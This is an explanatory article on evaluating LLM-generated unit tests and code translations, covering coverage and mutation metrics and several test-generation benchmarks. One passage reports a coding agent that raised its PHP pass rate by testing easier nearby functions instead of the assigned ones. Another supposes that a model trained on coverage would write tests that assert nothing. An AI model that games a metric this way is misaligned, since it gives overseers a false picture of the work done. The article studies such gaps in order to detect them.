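Branch coverage looks at decisions. An `if` statement has two possible outcomes, and the tests should produce both:

branch coverage = decision outcomes the tests produce / all possible outcomes × 100%

Branch coverage is stricter than line coverage. If a program subtracts a discount only for members, one test with a member can execute every line but covers only one of the condition's two outcomes.

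To measure the mutation score, a tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The tests kill a mutant if they pass on the original code and at least one fails on the mutant.

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants) × 100%

An equivalent mutant contains a change that doesn't alter the program's behaviour, so no test can kill it.

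Suppose a museum charges 5 for visitors under 12 and 10 for everyone else:

```
def price(age):
    if age < 12:
        return 5
    return 10
```

Here are three sets of tests and four planted faults:

| | Call `price(8)` and `price(30)`, assert nothing | Assert that 8 costs 5 and 30 costs 10 | Also assert that 12 costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | missed | caught | caught |
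| `return 10` becomes `return 11` | missed | caught | caught |
| `<` becomes `>=` | missed | caught | caught |
| `<` becomes `<=` | missed | missed | caught |
| Line and branch coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mutation score | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The first set of tests executes all the code but would not detect a wrong price. The last fault changes "under 12" to "up to 12", which affects only visitors who are exactly 12.

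A fifth mutant might replace `age < 12` with `age <= 11`. If ages are whole numbers, this is an equivalent mutant, and leaving it in the total would lower the best possible score to 80%. No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, so someone has to look for them by hand or accept a maximum score below 100%. Definitions of the score differ on whether to exclude equivalent mutants, and many divide by all mutants.

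*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in tests that models wrote. For one HumanEval problem translated into Java, the tests had 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%. In another problem, which involved checking dates, one mutant rejected the first day of a month. The model's tests missed this fault because they usually tried day 0 or days from the 2nd onwards. When the researchers showed the model which mutants had survived, its average mutation score on the HumanEval problems reached 89.5%. That figure isn't comparable with an ordinary mutation score, because the model had been told which faults to look for.

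Mutation score can also identify useful tests that coverage misses. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at Meta in which engineers accepted many generated tests that executed no new lines but substantially raised the mutation score. Measuring mutation score takes more computing time, however, because the tests have to run again for every mutant. On TestGenEval, Jain and colleagues allowed an hour per run, and 20% of the files still timed out.

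### Four benchmarks

*TestEval* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked 17 models to write 20 tests for each of 210 Python solutions to programming puzzles from the website LeetCode. GPT-4o mini's tests covered 98.8% of lines and 97.6% of branches, but many branches were easy to reach. For 498 of the 983 branches the study singled out, at least 99% of random inputs reached the branch. Models found it harder to reach a particular line on request, and most did little better when told which line to reach than when not told.

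TestGenEval, also from 2024, uses whole files from 11 of the SWE-bench projects. Tests by GPT-4o, the best of the ten models, covered 35.2% of lines, whereas the projects' own tests had a median coverage of 60.4%. Setting up the objects to test was often the difficult part. For example, Django's `QuerySet` class holds database records, and a test can create an empty one without a database. GPT-4o did this and its tests passed, while Llama 3.1 405B and Codestral tried to use parts of Django that don't exist. When asked to add the last test to a file of human-written tests, no model raised coverage by more than half a percentage point.

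*Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced UnLeakedTestBench, a set of 3,909 Python functions from public code. The researchers kept only functions with many branches, and excluded any with existing tests in The Stack v2 so that models were less likely to have memorised the answers. Twelve open models of 1.3 to 33 billion parameters wrote five tests per function and covered 30% of branches on average. The same models covered 82% on TestEval.

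The number of branches doesn't explain this gap. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B covered about 91% of branches on TestEval programs with a complexity of 10 to 15, but 43% on UnLeakedTestBench functions with a complexity of 10 to 20.

*XRepoTest* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-pro, write tests for 3,642 functions in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. The tests were run inside the original projects. In the standard set-up, the model received the function and the opening of its class, and had one attempt. The best pass rate in any language was 27%, and only 57% of the tests compiled on average.

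| Benchmark | Code to test | Models | Best line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TestEval | 210 Python puzzle solutions | 17, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% (GPT-4o mini) | not measured |
| TestGenEval | 1,210 Python files | 10, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B | 35.2% (GPT-4o) | 18.8% (GPT-4o) |
| UnLeakedTestBench | 3,909 Python functions | 12 open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder | 53.7% (Gemma 3 27B) | 56.3% (Qwen2.5-Coder 32B) |
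| XRepoTest | 3,642 functions in five languages | 14, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 43.5% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in Go) | 3.2% (average over models, in Go, Rust and Ruby) |

XRepoTest's scores are low partly because the models received little context. In most of the languages, the most common failure was a call to a function or library feature that doesn't exist. When GPT-5.2 also received the rest of the file, its pass rate in Go rose from 26% to 38% and its coverage from 41% to 58%.

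Le Quang and colleagues also gave part of the benchmark to Claude Code, an agent that could explore the project, run the tests it wrote and revise them. Its pass rate in Go was 98%, compared with 43% for a model with a single attempt. The agent's results are a better guide to what a programmer can expect from a coding agent, although newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

In PHP, the agent's pass rate rose from 48% to 60%, but coverage of the assigned functions fell from 50% to 17%. The agent had often tested easier nearby functions instead. Le Quang and colleagues detect this with the invocation rate, the share of tests that call the assigned function directly. For the PHP agent it was 28%, compared with 99% for single attempts.

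The invocation rate is a crude check because it is based only on whether the function's name appears among the calls. A test that calls the function counts even if it asserts nothing about the result. In Julia, several versions of a function can share a name, and the agent scored 100% while often running the wrong version.

### Counting the tests that fail

The coverage figures in the table don't all include the same kinds of tests. TestGenEval measures coverage only for tests that pass, while TestEval also counts tests with wrong assertions because they still execute the code. Only 44% of GPT-4o mini's tests had correct assertions, so its near-perfect coverage is a poor measure of how many of its tests a programmer could keep.

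UnLeakedTestBench's results are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues give an average accuracy of 41.32% in their abstract, but 12.57% in their detailed results. For the first test alone, accuracy was 12.69%, so about seven in eight functions had no correct first test. Under the benchmark's definition, a test that fails on the original code can't kill a mutant. If functions without a correct test counted as zero, the average mutation score for one test could not exceed 12.69%, but they report 20.32%. The calculation must either leave out functions without a passing test or depart from the definition in some other way.

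Leaving classes without working tests out of the average mutation score can reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), DeepSeek Chat averaged 94.6% and GPT-5.2 averaged 90.7%, but DeepSeek Chat produced tests that ran for only 17.8% of the 100 classes, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.2. If classes without working tests count as zero, DeepSeek Chat scores about 17% and GPT-5.2 about 71%.

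DeepSeek Chat's few working tests may also have been for the easier classes, in which case the 94.6% overstates its performance. A fair comparison either counts failures as zero or uses only the classes for which both models produced working tests.

### When the existing code is wrong

Suppose the museum's actual rule is that visitors aged 12 or under pay 5. Then `price` has a bug, and the fourth planted fault in the table, which changes `<` to `<=`, is the correct repair.

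As in the calendar example, a model given only the code will probably write a test that expects the buggy result, in this case that a 12-year-old pays 10. With the assertions for ages 8 and 30, this test reaches full coverage and a mutation score of 100%. The oracle problem also affects the grader. If a model were given the rule, it would assert that a 12-year-old pays 5, and the grader would reject that test because it fails on the current code.

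*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. Its method `StringUtils.equals` should report that two pieces of text are equal if they have the same contents. Java can store text in several types of object, and the faulty version returned false when the types differed. A model given the faulty version wrote a test asserting that "abc" in one type does not equal "abc" in another, but when given the repaired version, it asserted that they are equal.

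Both tests pass on the code the model received, so a grader that runs only that code can't identify the correct test. For this reason, Jain and colleagues recommend that developers check and approve every generated test.

### Whether the scores predict real bugs

Zhao and colleagues tested the two measures against real bugs. They selected 318 faulty methods (Java functions) from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects that includes the code before and after each repair. They had 11 models write tests for both versions of each method. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, so there were 13 settings, which produced 101,123 tests in total. A set of tests detected a bug if at least one test passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

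They used two mutation scores. The raw score divides the number of killed mutants by the number of all mutants of the method. The normalised score counts only the mutants on code the tests reach. If the only test for `price` asserts that an 8-year-old pays 5, it kills two of the four mutants in the table, for a raw score of 50%. The test never reaches `return 10`, so the normalised score leaves out the mutant on that line and is two out of three, or 67%.

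When the models wrote tests from the repaired code, those with higher scores generally detected more bugs. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the share of bugs detected, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none:

| Measure, averaged over methods | All tests | Ten tests per method |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mutation score | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Branch coverage | 0.861 | 0.858 |
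| Statement coverage (close to line coverage) | 0.617 | 0.589 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.493 | 0.532 |

The normalised score probably predicts less well because it ignores code that the tests never reach, where they can't detect any bug.

Two earlier studies of mostly human-written tests, one led by Inozemtseva and the other by Papadakis, found that such correlations largely disappear when all test sets are the same size. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the sets were built. The earlier researchers drew tests at random from a whole project, so a larger set automatically covered more code and caught more bugs. In the new study, each model wrote a set for one method and decided how many tests to include.

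The correlations use only 13 data points, and two of the models appear twice. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the branch coverage correlation is roughly 0.59 to 0.96. The study is therefore stronger evidence for a positive relationship than for preferring branch coverage to statement coverage.

Within a single model, the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. This suggests that a high score on a particular method is poor evidence that the tests would catch a bug there. It doesn't show that improving the tests for a method is useless. Zhao and colleagues compared random selections of 100 methods, and each model had only one set of tests per method, so the selections differed mainly in which methods they contained.

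When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, the correlations were also weak in every comparison, so coverage no longer indicated which models would find the bug. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for this case because mutation testing needs tests that pass on the original code. That requirement would have excluded the tests that exposed the bug.

### Gaps behind a good score

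In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined tests written by language models to see which inputs and which parts of the code they tend to miss. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder 30B write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods. Of the 14,320 resulting sets of tests, 72% ran successfully and contained real tests.

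The working tests nearly always covered both true and false where a function accepts either. They included a negative number in only 24% of the cases where one was possible, a missing value (`null` in Java) in 35%, and an empty text or list in 39%. These kinds of input were covered least often for every model and prompting method.

A test suite can have such a gap despite full branch coverage. Suppose a function begins with `if (obj == null || obj.isEmpty())`, which checks whether a text is missing or empty. A test with an empty text and another with "abc" cover both outcomes of the `if`, but neither tries a missing text. If somebody later deleted the null check, the function would crash on a missing text, yet both tests would still pass. A mutation tool might also miss the gap, because a common mutant reverses the null check and the test with "abc" can catch that.

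Standard mutation tools also plant few faults in code that raises or handles errors. PIT, a tool for Java, produced mutants for only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error and 45% of the catch blocks, which handle errors. Shi and colleagues wrote their own mutants, which emptied each catch block or removed each statement that raised an error. The tests detected the change in only 10% of the catch blocks and 48% of the error-raising statements.

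Some of these figures may exaggerate the gaps. The software that classified the inputs couldn't determine 29% of the values that tests passed to the functions, and it gave no credit for them. It also required a null test for every input that could technically be null, even if the function's users would never pass a null value.

Shi and colleagues didn't measure real bugs, so they can't say how many more a programmer would find by filling the gaps. They also treated the existing code as correct. In 623 sets of tests, an assertion didn't match the code's behavior, and they classed every such case as an error in the tests. If any of the functions had a bug, a test that correctly exposed it would have been classed as an error too.

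Their findings are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues. If every model neglects null inputs, all the models' tests will find fewer bugs, but the models' ranking may barely change. A benchmark that uses branch coverage can then rank the models correctly and still give a programmer false confidence in the tests.

The studies disagree more about whether mutation score is the better predictor. Jain and colleagues prefer it to coverage, citing earlier research, as do Wang, Xu and colleagues. In the comparison across models, however, Zhao and colleagues found almost no difference between raw mutation score and branch coverage, probably because models usually add assertions without being asked, so tests that execute more code also check more of it. Tests like the first set for `price` execute more code without checking more of it, and a model trained to maximise coverage might produce many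 of them. Mutation score is therefore the safer choice if the model has any incentive to raise coverage for its own sake.

### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models at protecting correct code against later mistakes | Branch coverage, plus raw mutation score if computing time allows | The share of tasks with working tests, and whether failures count as zero |
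| Check whether tests assert anything useful | Mutation score | The mutation tool, and how it treats equivalent mutants |
| Check whether an agent tested the assigned code | Coverage of that code and invocation rate | The pass rate |
| Find out what kinds of input or code a model neglects | Separate scores for each kind, as Shi and colleagues calculate | The share of inputs that the software couldn't classify |
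| Rank models at finding bugs already in the code | The share of known bugs that the tests detect | Whether the model saw the faulty or the repaired code |

For the last purpose, a builder needs real bugs with known repairs, which are much harder to collect than ordinary functions. Defects4J contains 854 bugs, but Zhao and colleagues got only 318 suitable methods from it. The model should receive only the faulty version, since the repaired one already shows the correct behaviour. It also needs another source for that behaviour, such as documentation or, in benchmarks like SWT-Bench, a bug report.

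## Writing a test that reproduces a reported bug

A model that sees only faulty code tends to write tests that the faulty code passes. An issue helps because it usually describes what the program should have done. SWT-Bench makes use of this by adapting SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks to ask for tests instead of a patch. For the Django username bug, a test could check that Django rejects `alice` followed by a line break. The grader runs the tests before and after applying the gold patch. As Mündler and colleagues point out, this grading method works for any bug with a known fix, even if nobody wrote tests for it.

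The second run, on the fixed code, matters because a test can easily fail on the old code for reasons unrelated to the bug. For example, a test with a misspelt function name fails both before and after the fix.

### What counts as success

A model solves an SWT-Bench task if at least one of its tests is fail-to-pass and none of them fails after the fix. Four tests for the faulty calendar function, which treats 1900 as a leap year, show the possible outcomes:

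| Test | Old code | Repaired code | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert is_leap(1900) == False` | fails | passes | reproduces the bug |
| `assert is_leap(2000) == True` | passes | passes | harmless, but not enough alone |
| `assert is_leap(1900) == "no"` | fails | fails | the task counts as failed |
| `assert is_leap(1900) == True` | passes | fails | the task counts as failed |

A model that submitted all four would fail the task, even though its first test is correct. Before submitting, the model can check that a test fails on the old code, but not that it passes after the fix, because it never sees the gold patch.

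SWT-Bench also reports change coverage, the share of the repaired code that the new tests reach:

change coverage = changed lines that the new tests run / all changed lines that can run × 100%

The changed lines include those the gold patch removes, which the grader measures on the old code, and those it adds, which the grader measures on the repaired code. Documentation and settings don't count, because no test runs them. On SWT-Bench Lite, a subset of 276 tasks, the developers' own tests average 72%.

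As with ordinary coverage, a high score doesn't mean that a test detects the bug. The test for the year 2000 scores 100% because it runs the one line that the calendar's gold patch changes, but it passes despite the bug.

The best system in the 2024 experiments, SWE-agent with GPT-4 and an instruction to run its tests before submitting, solved 18.5% of the Lite tasks. The SWT-Bench leaderboard has since listed a system from Mistral AI at 89.1%, with the next entry at 52.5%. However, the leaderboard covers two subsets, and scores from different subsets aren't strictly comparable.

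Writing a test for a bug and fixing it proved to be separate skills. Without the extra instruction, SWE-agent wrote a successful test for 44 of the 276 Lite tasks and fixed the bug in 50. It did both in only seven, when chance alone would produce about eight. In a simpler set-up with one attempt and no tools, giving GPT-4 the file where the test belonged raised its success rate from 8.1% to 15.1%. Giving it the gold patch (the correct fix) raised the rate only to 10.5%, and an incorrect patch helped just as much.

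### TDD-Bench in Python and Java

Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024) built a similar benchmark, *TDD-Bench Verified*, from SWE-bench Verified. TDD stands for test-driven development, the practice of writing tests before the code.

| | SWT-Bench | TDD-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,294 SWE-bench tasks | 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| Tasks dropped | 311 where the gold patch didn't reliably pass the developers' tests | 7 whose environment wouldn't build, and 44 whose tests weren't fail-to-pass or ran none of the changed lines |
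| Tasks left | 1,983 | 449 |
| What the grader runs | Every test in the files that the model edited | Only the tests that the model added or changed |
| Main score | Success rate, with change coverage beside it | Success multiplied by coverage of the changed lines |

TDD-Bench runs only the new tests, which makes their coverage easy to measure, whereas SWT-Bench has to subtract what the existing tests cover. Its score also gives less credit to a test that reproduces the bug but doesn't run all of the repaired code. In `django__django-13401`, Django wrongly treated fields that two classes inherit from a common parent as equal. GPT-4o's test checked that the fields differ and covered 71% of the changed lines. The developer's test also checked how Django sorts the fields, and covered 96%.

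These differences seem to matter little for a system's overall result. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) reports that one tool scored 37.0% on both TDD-Bench Verified and SWT-Bench's Verified subset. The paper's newer tool, e-Otter++, writes ten tests per issue and picks one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 63.0% on TDD-Bench Verified but only 42.7% on 267 tasks newer than the model's training cutoff. Contamination may explain part of the drop, but the newer tasks also come from less popular projects, where the issues may be less clear.

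The same team assembled 250 Java tasks from two multilingual bug-fixing benchmarks for *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026). As in Go or Rust, a Java test that calls a function introduced by the fix fails to compile against the old code, and the grader counts this as a failing test. A Java version of e-Otter++ succeeded on 46.4% of the tasks with GPT-5.2 and 43.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

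The researchers also tested a simpler version of the tool on 150 issues from a private IBM project. It had solved 40% of the public tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it solved 4% of the private ones. Its success rate rose to 20% when the issues included the names of new classes and functions, which a model had extracted from the real fix. Most of the private issues (84%) asked for new features, and a test writer is unlikely to guess the name a programmer will give a new function. On the 24 private bugs, the tool succeeded 46% of the time with these hints, close to its 44% on the public bugs without them.

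### Eight languages

To build *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) started with 2,132 bug-fixing tasks in Python, Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. They dropped 169 because the developers' tests didn't behave as expected before and after the gold patch, or gave unreliable results. This left 1,963 tasks from 51 repositories. To save money, they ran their experiments on 340 of these, with 40 or 45 per language.

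| Model and scaffold | A test fails on the old code | At least one fail-to-pass test | Success | Success in Python | Success in C++ | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 89.1% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 82.5% | 52.5% | $1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, MOpenHands | 85.3% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 67.5% | 42.5% | $0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 84.1% | 69.1% | 56.5% | 67.5% | 45.0% | $0.44 |
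| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MOpenHands | 83.8% | 64.7% | 55.3% | 62.5% | 42.5% | $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 80.9% | 59.7% | 51.2% | 67.5% | 37.5% | $0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MOpenHands | 82.7% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 37.5% | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MOpenHands | 82.9% | 54.4% | 47.4% | 57.5% | 35.0% | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 81.8% | 53.2% | 43.5% | 62.5% | 32.5% | $0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MSWE-agent | 75.6% | 46.8% | 40.0% | 47.5% | 25.0% | $0.03 |
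| Claude Sonnet 5, MSWE-agent | 54.1% | 36.5% | 31.2% | 42.5% | 17.5% | $0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MSWE-agent | 29.1% | 19.1% | 17.6% | 30.0% | 2.5% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MSWE-agent | 25.6% | 13.8% | 11.8% | 20.0% | 2.5% | $0.04 |

Python was the only language in which all 12 combinations beat their own overall score, so a Python-only benchmark probably overstates how well models do this job. All 12 fell below their overall score in Go and C++. The C++ tasks may simply be harder, because they come from the largest repositories, which average nearly a million lines, and the developers' own tests for them are the longest. The results for single languages are also imprecise. With 40 tasks, Opus 5's 52.5% in C++ has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the model scored slightly lower in Java (50.0%).

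DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 11.8% with MSWE-agent and 55.3% with MOpenHands. With MSWE-agent, it seldom produced a test that failed on the old code. Kusama and colleagues suggest that MOpenHands did better because it lets a model run any command and revise its work after seeing the result, while MSWE-agent offers a more restricted set of tools. Some of the gap may also come from the wording of the prompts. MSWE-agent's prompt still contained advice from its bug-fixing version to start fixing the bug after reproducing it, whereas the MOpenHands prompt told the model not to fix anything.

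With MOpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved only nine fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 5, at about a thirty-fifth of the cost.

### When one good test is not enough

Opus 5 wrote at least one fail-to-pass test for 270 of the 340 tasks but fully solved only 222. In the other 48, it reproduced the bug, but at least one test failed after the fix.

Adding new tests can make an existing test fail. Catch2, a tool for testing C++ programs, failed to report certain unexpected errors. An agent wrote four tests for this bug, and all four were fail-to-pass. But Catch2 has an existing test that runs many others and compares their combined output with a saved copy. The new tests changed that output, so the existing test failed. A programmer adding the new tests would have had to update the saved copy too.

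Anyone who only wanted to check a patch could run just those four tests. But if one of the model's own tests is wrong, a programmer with no correct fix can't easily tell which test to trust. In that case, the stricter success rate is the better guide to how useful the tests are.

In another 33 tasks, Opus 5's tests failed on the old code but none passed after the fix. Kusama and colleagues describe several such failures from their experiments. For ripgrep, a search tool, an agent's test checked for line numbers in the output but left out the option that turns them on. For Ponyc, a compiler, an agent wrote a working test and then broke it by adding a second test with the same name, so the file no longer compiled.

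Some issues leave out conditions that a test needs. A user of Day.js, a library for handling dates, reported that a certain date should appear as "4 months ago". That output is correct only around August 2020, so the test has to set the clock to that time. One agent did this and succeeded in one run, but in others it submitted an empty file or nothing.

### A classification of 435 failures

Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) classified 435 failing tests by hand in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*. The tests came from OpenHands, a general coding agent, and AssertFlip, which writes a test that passes on the faulty code and then reverses its assertion. Each tool ran with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, both small, older models.

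| Group | Fault | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical (258) | Error in the environment | 120 | Astropy: the program that runs the tests stopped at an unknown option |
| | Wrong use of a library | 101 | Django: the test used a database table without creating it |
| | Output in another format | 26 | xarray: the test expected two names in the opposite order |
| | No test | 7 | Matplotlib: the tool submitted a to-do list |
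| | Wrong file path | 4 | Matplotlib: the test referred to a missing script |
| Faulty test design (158) | Steps that don't trigger the bug | 65 | Matplotlib: the test replaced a drawing function instead of checking the picture |
| | Wrong assertion | 58 | Astropy: the test accepted only an empty list, though a list of file formats was also valid |
| | Wrong input or stand-in object | 35 | pytest: a stand-in for a file didn't behave like a real file |
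| Misunderstood issue (19) | Missed special case | 13 | Matplotlib: the test overlooked that a copy still shared data with the original |
| | Misread description | 6 | Django: the test left out a database migration that the issue required |

Mechanical faults make up 59% of the failures and misunderstandings only 4%, but these shares depend heavily on the systems tested. OpenHands with GPT-4o-mini produced 81 of the 120 environment errors, and 92% of its tests failed. With GPT-5-mini, its failure rate fell to 39%. Current models probably make fewer mechanical mistakes, so other kinds would make up a larger share of their failures. Some environment errors may not be the model's fault. The unknown option in the Astropy example could have come from the command that started the tests.

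Filippelli and colleagues then tried to repair 11 failures by adding a sentence to each issue and running AssertFlip with GPT-5-mini again. For the Astropy test that accepted only an empty list, they asked the model to make its assertions cover all possible file formats. Seven of the 11 new tests succeeded: all three with wrong assertions, both with wrong inputs, and two of the six that had misused a library.

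The researchers wrote each sentence after seeing why the earlier test had failed, which a user with a new bug wouldn't know. They also don't report rerunning the tool with the original descriptions, so some of the seven might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

### Using generated tests to filter patches

If a programmer has several candidate patches for a bug but no test for it, a model could write the test, and the programmer could discard every patch that fails it. The precision of this filter is the share of the remaining patches that are correct. Its recall is the share of correct patches that it keeps.

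Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both the patches and the tests. Using the tests to filter the patches more than doubled precision, to 47.8%, but discarded four out of five correct patches (20% recall).

Ahmed and colleagues used tests generated with e-Otter++ to filter patches from stronger agents on SWE-bench Verified. For one system based on Claude 4 Opus, filtering with tests written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised precision from 74.2% to 78.8%, with a recall of 72.6%. Tests written by GPT-4o raised precision to 81.5%, but recall fell to 57.7%.

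Recall is much higher than in 2024, but the filter still discards many good patches. Out of every 100 patches from the Claude 4 Opus system, the first filter would remove about 11 wrong ones and 20 correct ones. Filtering can still be worthwhile if other patches are available, or if a wrong patch would do far more harm than a missing one. Someone with a single patch would do better to examine it more closely after a failed test than to discard it.

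A patch can pass a generated test and still be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites an experiment on 449 tasks in which 50 of 229 patches that had passed generated tests failed the hidden tests. In a second set of patches, 58 of 176 failed them.

Patches can also help choose between tests. When e-Otter++ with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran its ten candidate tests on five model-written patches and preferred tests that passed on at least one patch, its success rate on TDD-Bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 63.0%. But if the same model writes the tests and the patches, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the issue. Ahmed and colleagues therefore suggest using one system to write the patches for selecting tests and another to write the patch under review.

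### Tests that fit only one fix

Both SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench check a test against a single gold patch, so they don't measure whether a different correct fix would also pass. In one of the Java tasks, a function sometimes returned nothing and sometimes an empty list of characters. The user asked for consistent behaviour and didn't mind which result it was. The developer's test requires an empty list each time. The e-Otter++ test requires two calls to return the same list object, which the gold patch happens to do. A fix that created a new empty list for each call would satisfy the user but fail this test.

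Relying on one patch can also make a reasonable test look wrong. Users of Express, a web server toolkit, wanted errors from asynchronous functions (which finish their work later) to reach the program's normal error handling. The gold patch does this only for functions explicitly marked as asynchronous. An agent first wrote a test with such a function, which worked. To satisfy the project's style checker, the agent then switched to an ordinary function that reports its error in the same delayed way. The new test failed even with the gold patch applied, but a more general fix could have passed it.

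*SWEPatchTest*, which checks each set of tests against many patches, shows how common the problem is. It has 619 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, with an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task. Results for three models, each in its own developer's scaffold, were:

| Model | Reproduces the bug by the gold-patch rule | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | All three without error |
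|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches but also half of the correct ones. A high rejection rate means little by itself, because a test with an impossible expected value rejects every patch. The last column is strict because one mistake among more than 130 patches fails a task, and larger pools would lower its rates further. *SWEPatchTest* also leaves out tasks that most systems found easy, so these rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary issues.

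The labels have limits too, because a "correct" patch is one that passes the official tests. One task concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test passed with the gold patch, but it also required an error message when the setting was empty. The issue doesn't include this requirement, so the test rejected a correct patch. The test also accepted a patch labeled wrong because, unlike the official tests, it didn't check the order of the addresses. The issue doesn't mention the order either, so that patch may be a good fix. To settle such a disagreement, someone has to compare both the generated and official tests with the issue.

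## Translating functions, files and small repositories

Translation avoids much of the oracle problem because the new program must behave like the old one, so the grader can run the old program on any input to find the expected result. If the old program has a bug, a faithful translation repeats it, and programmers can fix it later.

### The same outputs for the same inputs

Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues (2026), in *ReCodeAgent*, define a correct translation function by function. Suppose f is a function in the old program and g is its counterpart in the new one. For every input x,

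g(x′) ≃ f(x)

where x′ is the same value expressed in the new language, and ≃ means that an observer can't tell the two results apart. Nobody can try every input, so a benchmark checks a sample. For their 2020 translation model, TransCoder, Lachaux and colleagues reported the share of functions that passed on every tested input, which they called computational accuracy.

Only 3.1% of TransCoder's translations from C++ to Java matched the human-written reference exactly, but 60.9% gave the right outputs. BLEU, which measures how much text a translation shares with the reference, was also a poor guide to correctness. TransCoder's Python translations had similar BLEU scores whether the original was in C++ (70.1) or Java (68.1), but 44.5% of the translations from C++ were correct, compared with 35.0% of those from Java.

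### Where a literal translation goes wrong

Here is a Python function that halves a whole number, followed by a literal translation into Java:

```
def half(n):
    return n // 2

static int half(int n) {
    return n / 2;
}
```

Python's `//` rounds down, while Java's `/` drops the fraction when both numbers are whole:

| Input | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| −6 | −3 | −3 |
| −7 | −4 | −3 |

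The Java version fails only for negative odd numbers, so tests that don't include one miss the fault. About a quarter of the whole numbers from −100 to 100 are negative and odd, so a set of ten drawn at random misses the fault about 6% of the time. The correct Java expression is `Math.floorDiv(n, 2)`. Remainders also differ. `-7 % 2` is 1 in Python and −1 in Java, so checking for odd numbers with `n % 2 == 1` fails in Java when the odd number is negative.

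Large numbers cause similar trouble because Python's whole numbers can grow without limit, while Java's `int` type stops at 2,147,483,647 and then silently wraps round to negative values. The product of the numbers from 1 to 12 is 479,001,600, which fits in an `int`. Multiplying it by 13 gives 6,227,020,800 in Python but 1,932,053,504 in Java. Java's `BigInteger` type doesn't have this limit, but a test that expects an `int` may not compile if the function returns a `BigInteger`. Translating from Java to Python can also go wrong, because some Java code relies on the wrapping, for instance to compute short numeric codes for pieces of text. In a literal Python version, the numbers would keep growing and the results would differ.

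### Functions and single files

TransCoder's test set consists of functions from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes solutions to the same problems in several languages. HumanEval-X extends the 164 HumanEval problems to other languages. The Python functions average 12 lines in TransCoder's set and 8 in HumanEval-X. Most inputs are numbers, text or lists, which every common language has, so equivalent test calls are fairly easy to write in each language.

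CodeNet and AVATAR contain complete programs, mostly from programming contests. The Python programs that researchers have used as translation tasks are still short, averaging 12 and 18 lines, but they are easier to test. A contest program reads and prints text, so the same input and expected output work in any language.

Pan and colleagues used both collections in *Lost in Translation*, a 2024 study of 1,700 code samples in C, C++, Go, Java and Python. The models of the time translated between 2.1% and 47.3% of the samples correctly. The study sorted the bugs into 15 categories. Some translations broke the target language's rules or called library functions that behave differently in that language. Others lacked imports, left out part of the original logic, chose the wrong data type, misread the input or misformatted the output.

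*Skeleton-Guided-Translation* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that 77.8% of failures were compilation errors. A compiler reports these immediately, and a current agent can usually read the message and try again. A wrong result for `half(-7)` produces no message, so faults like it probably make up a larger share of the failures that remain after retries.

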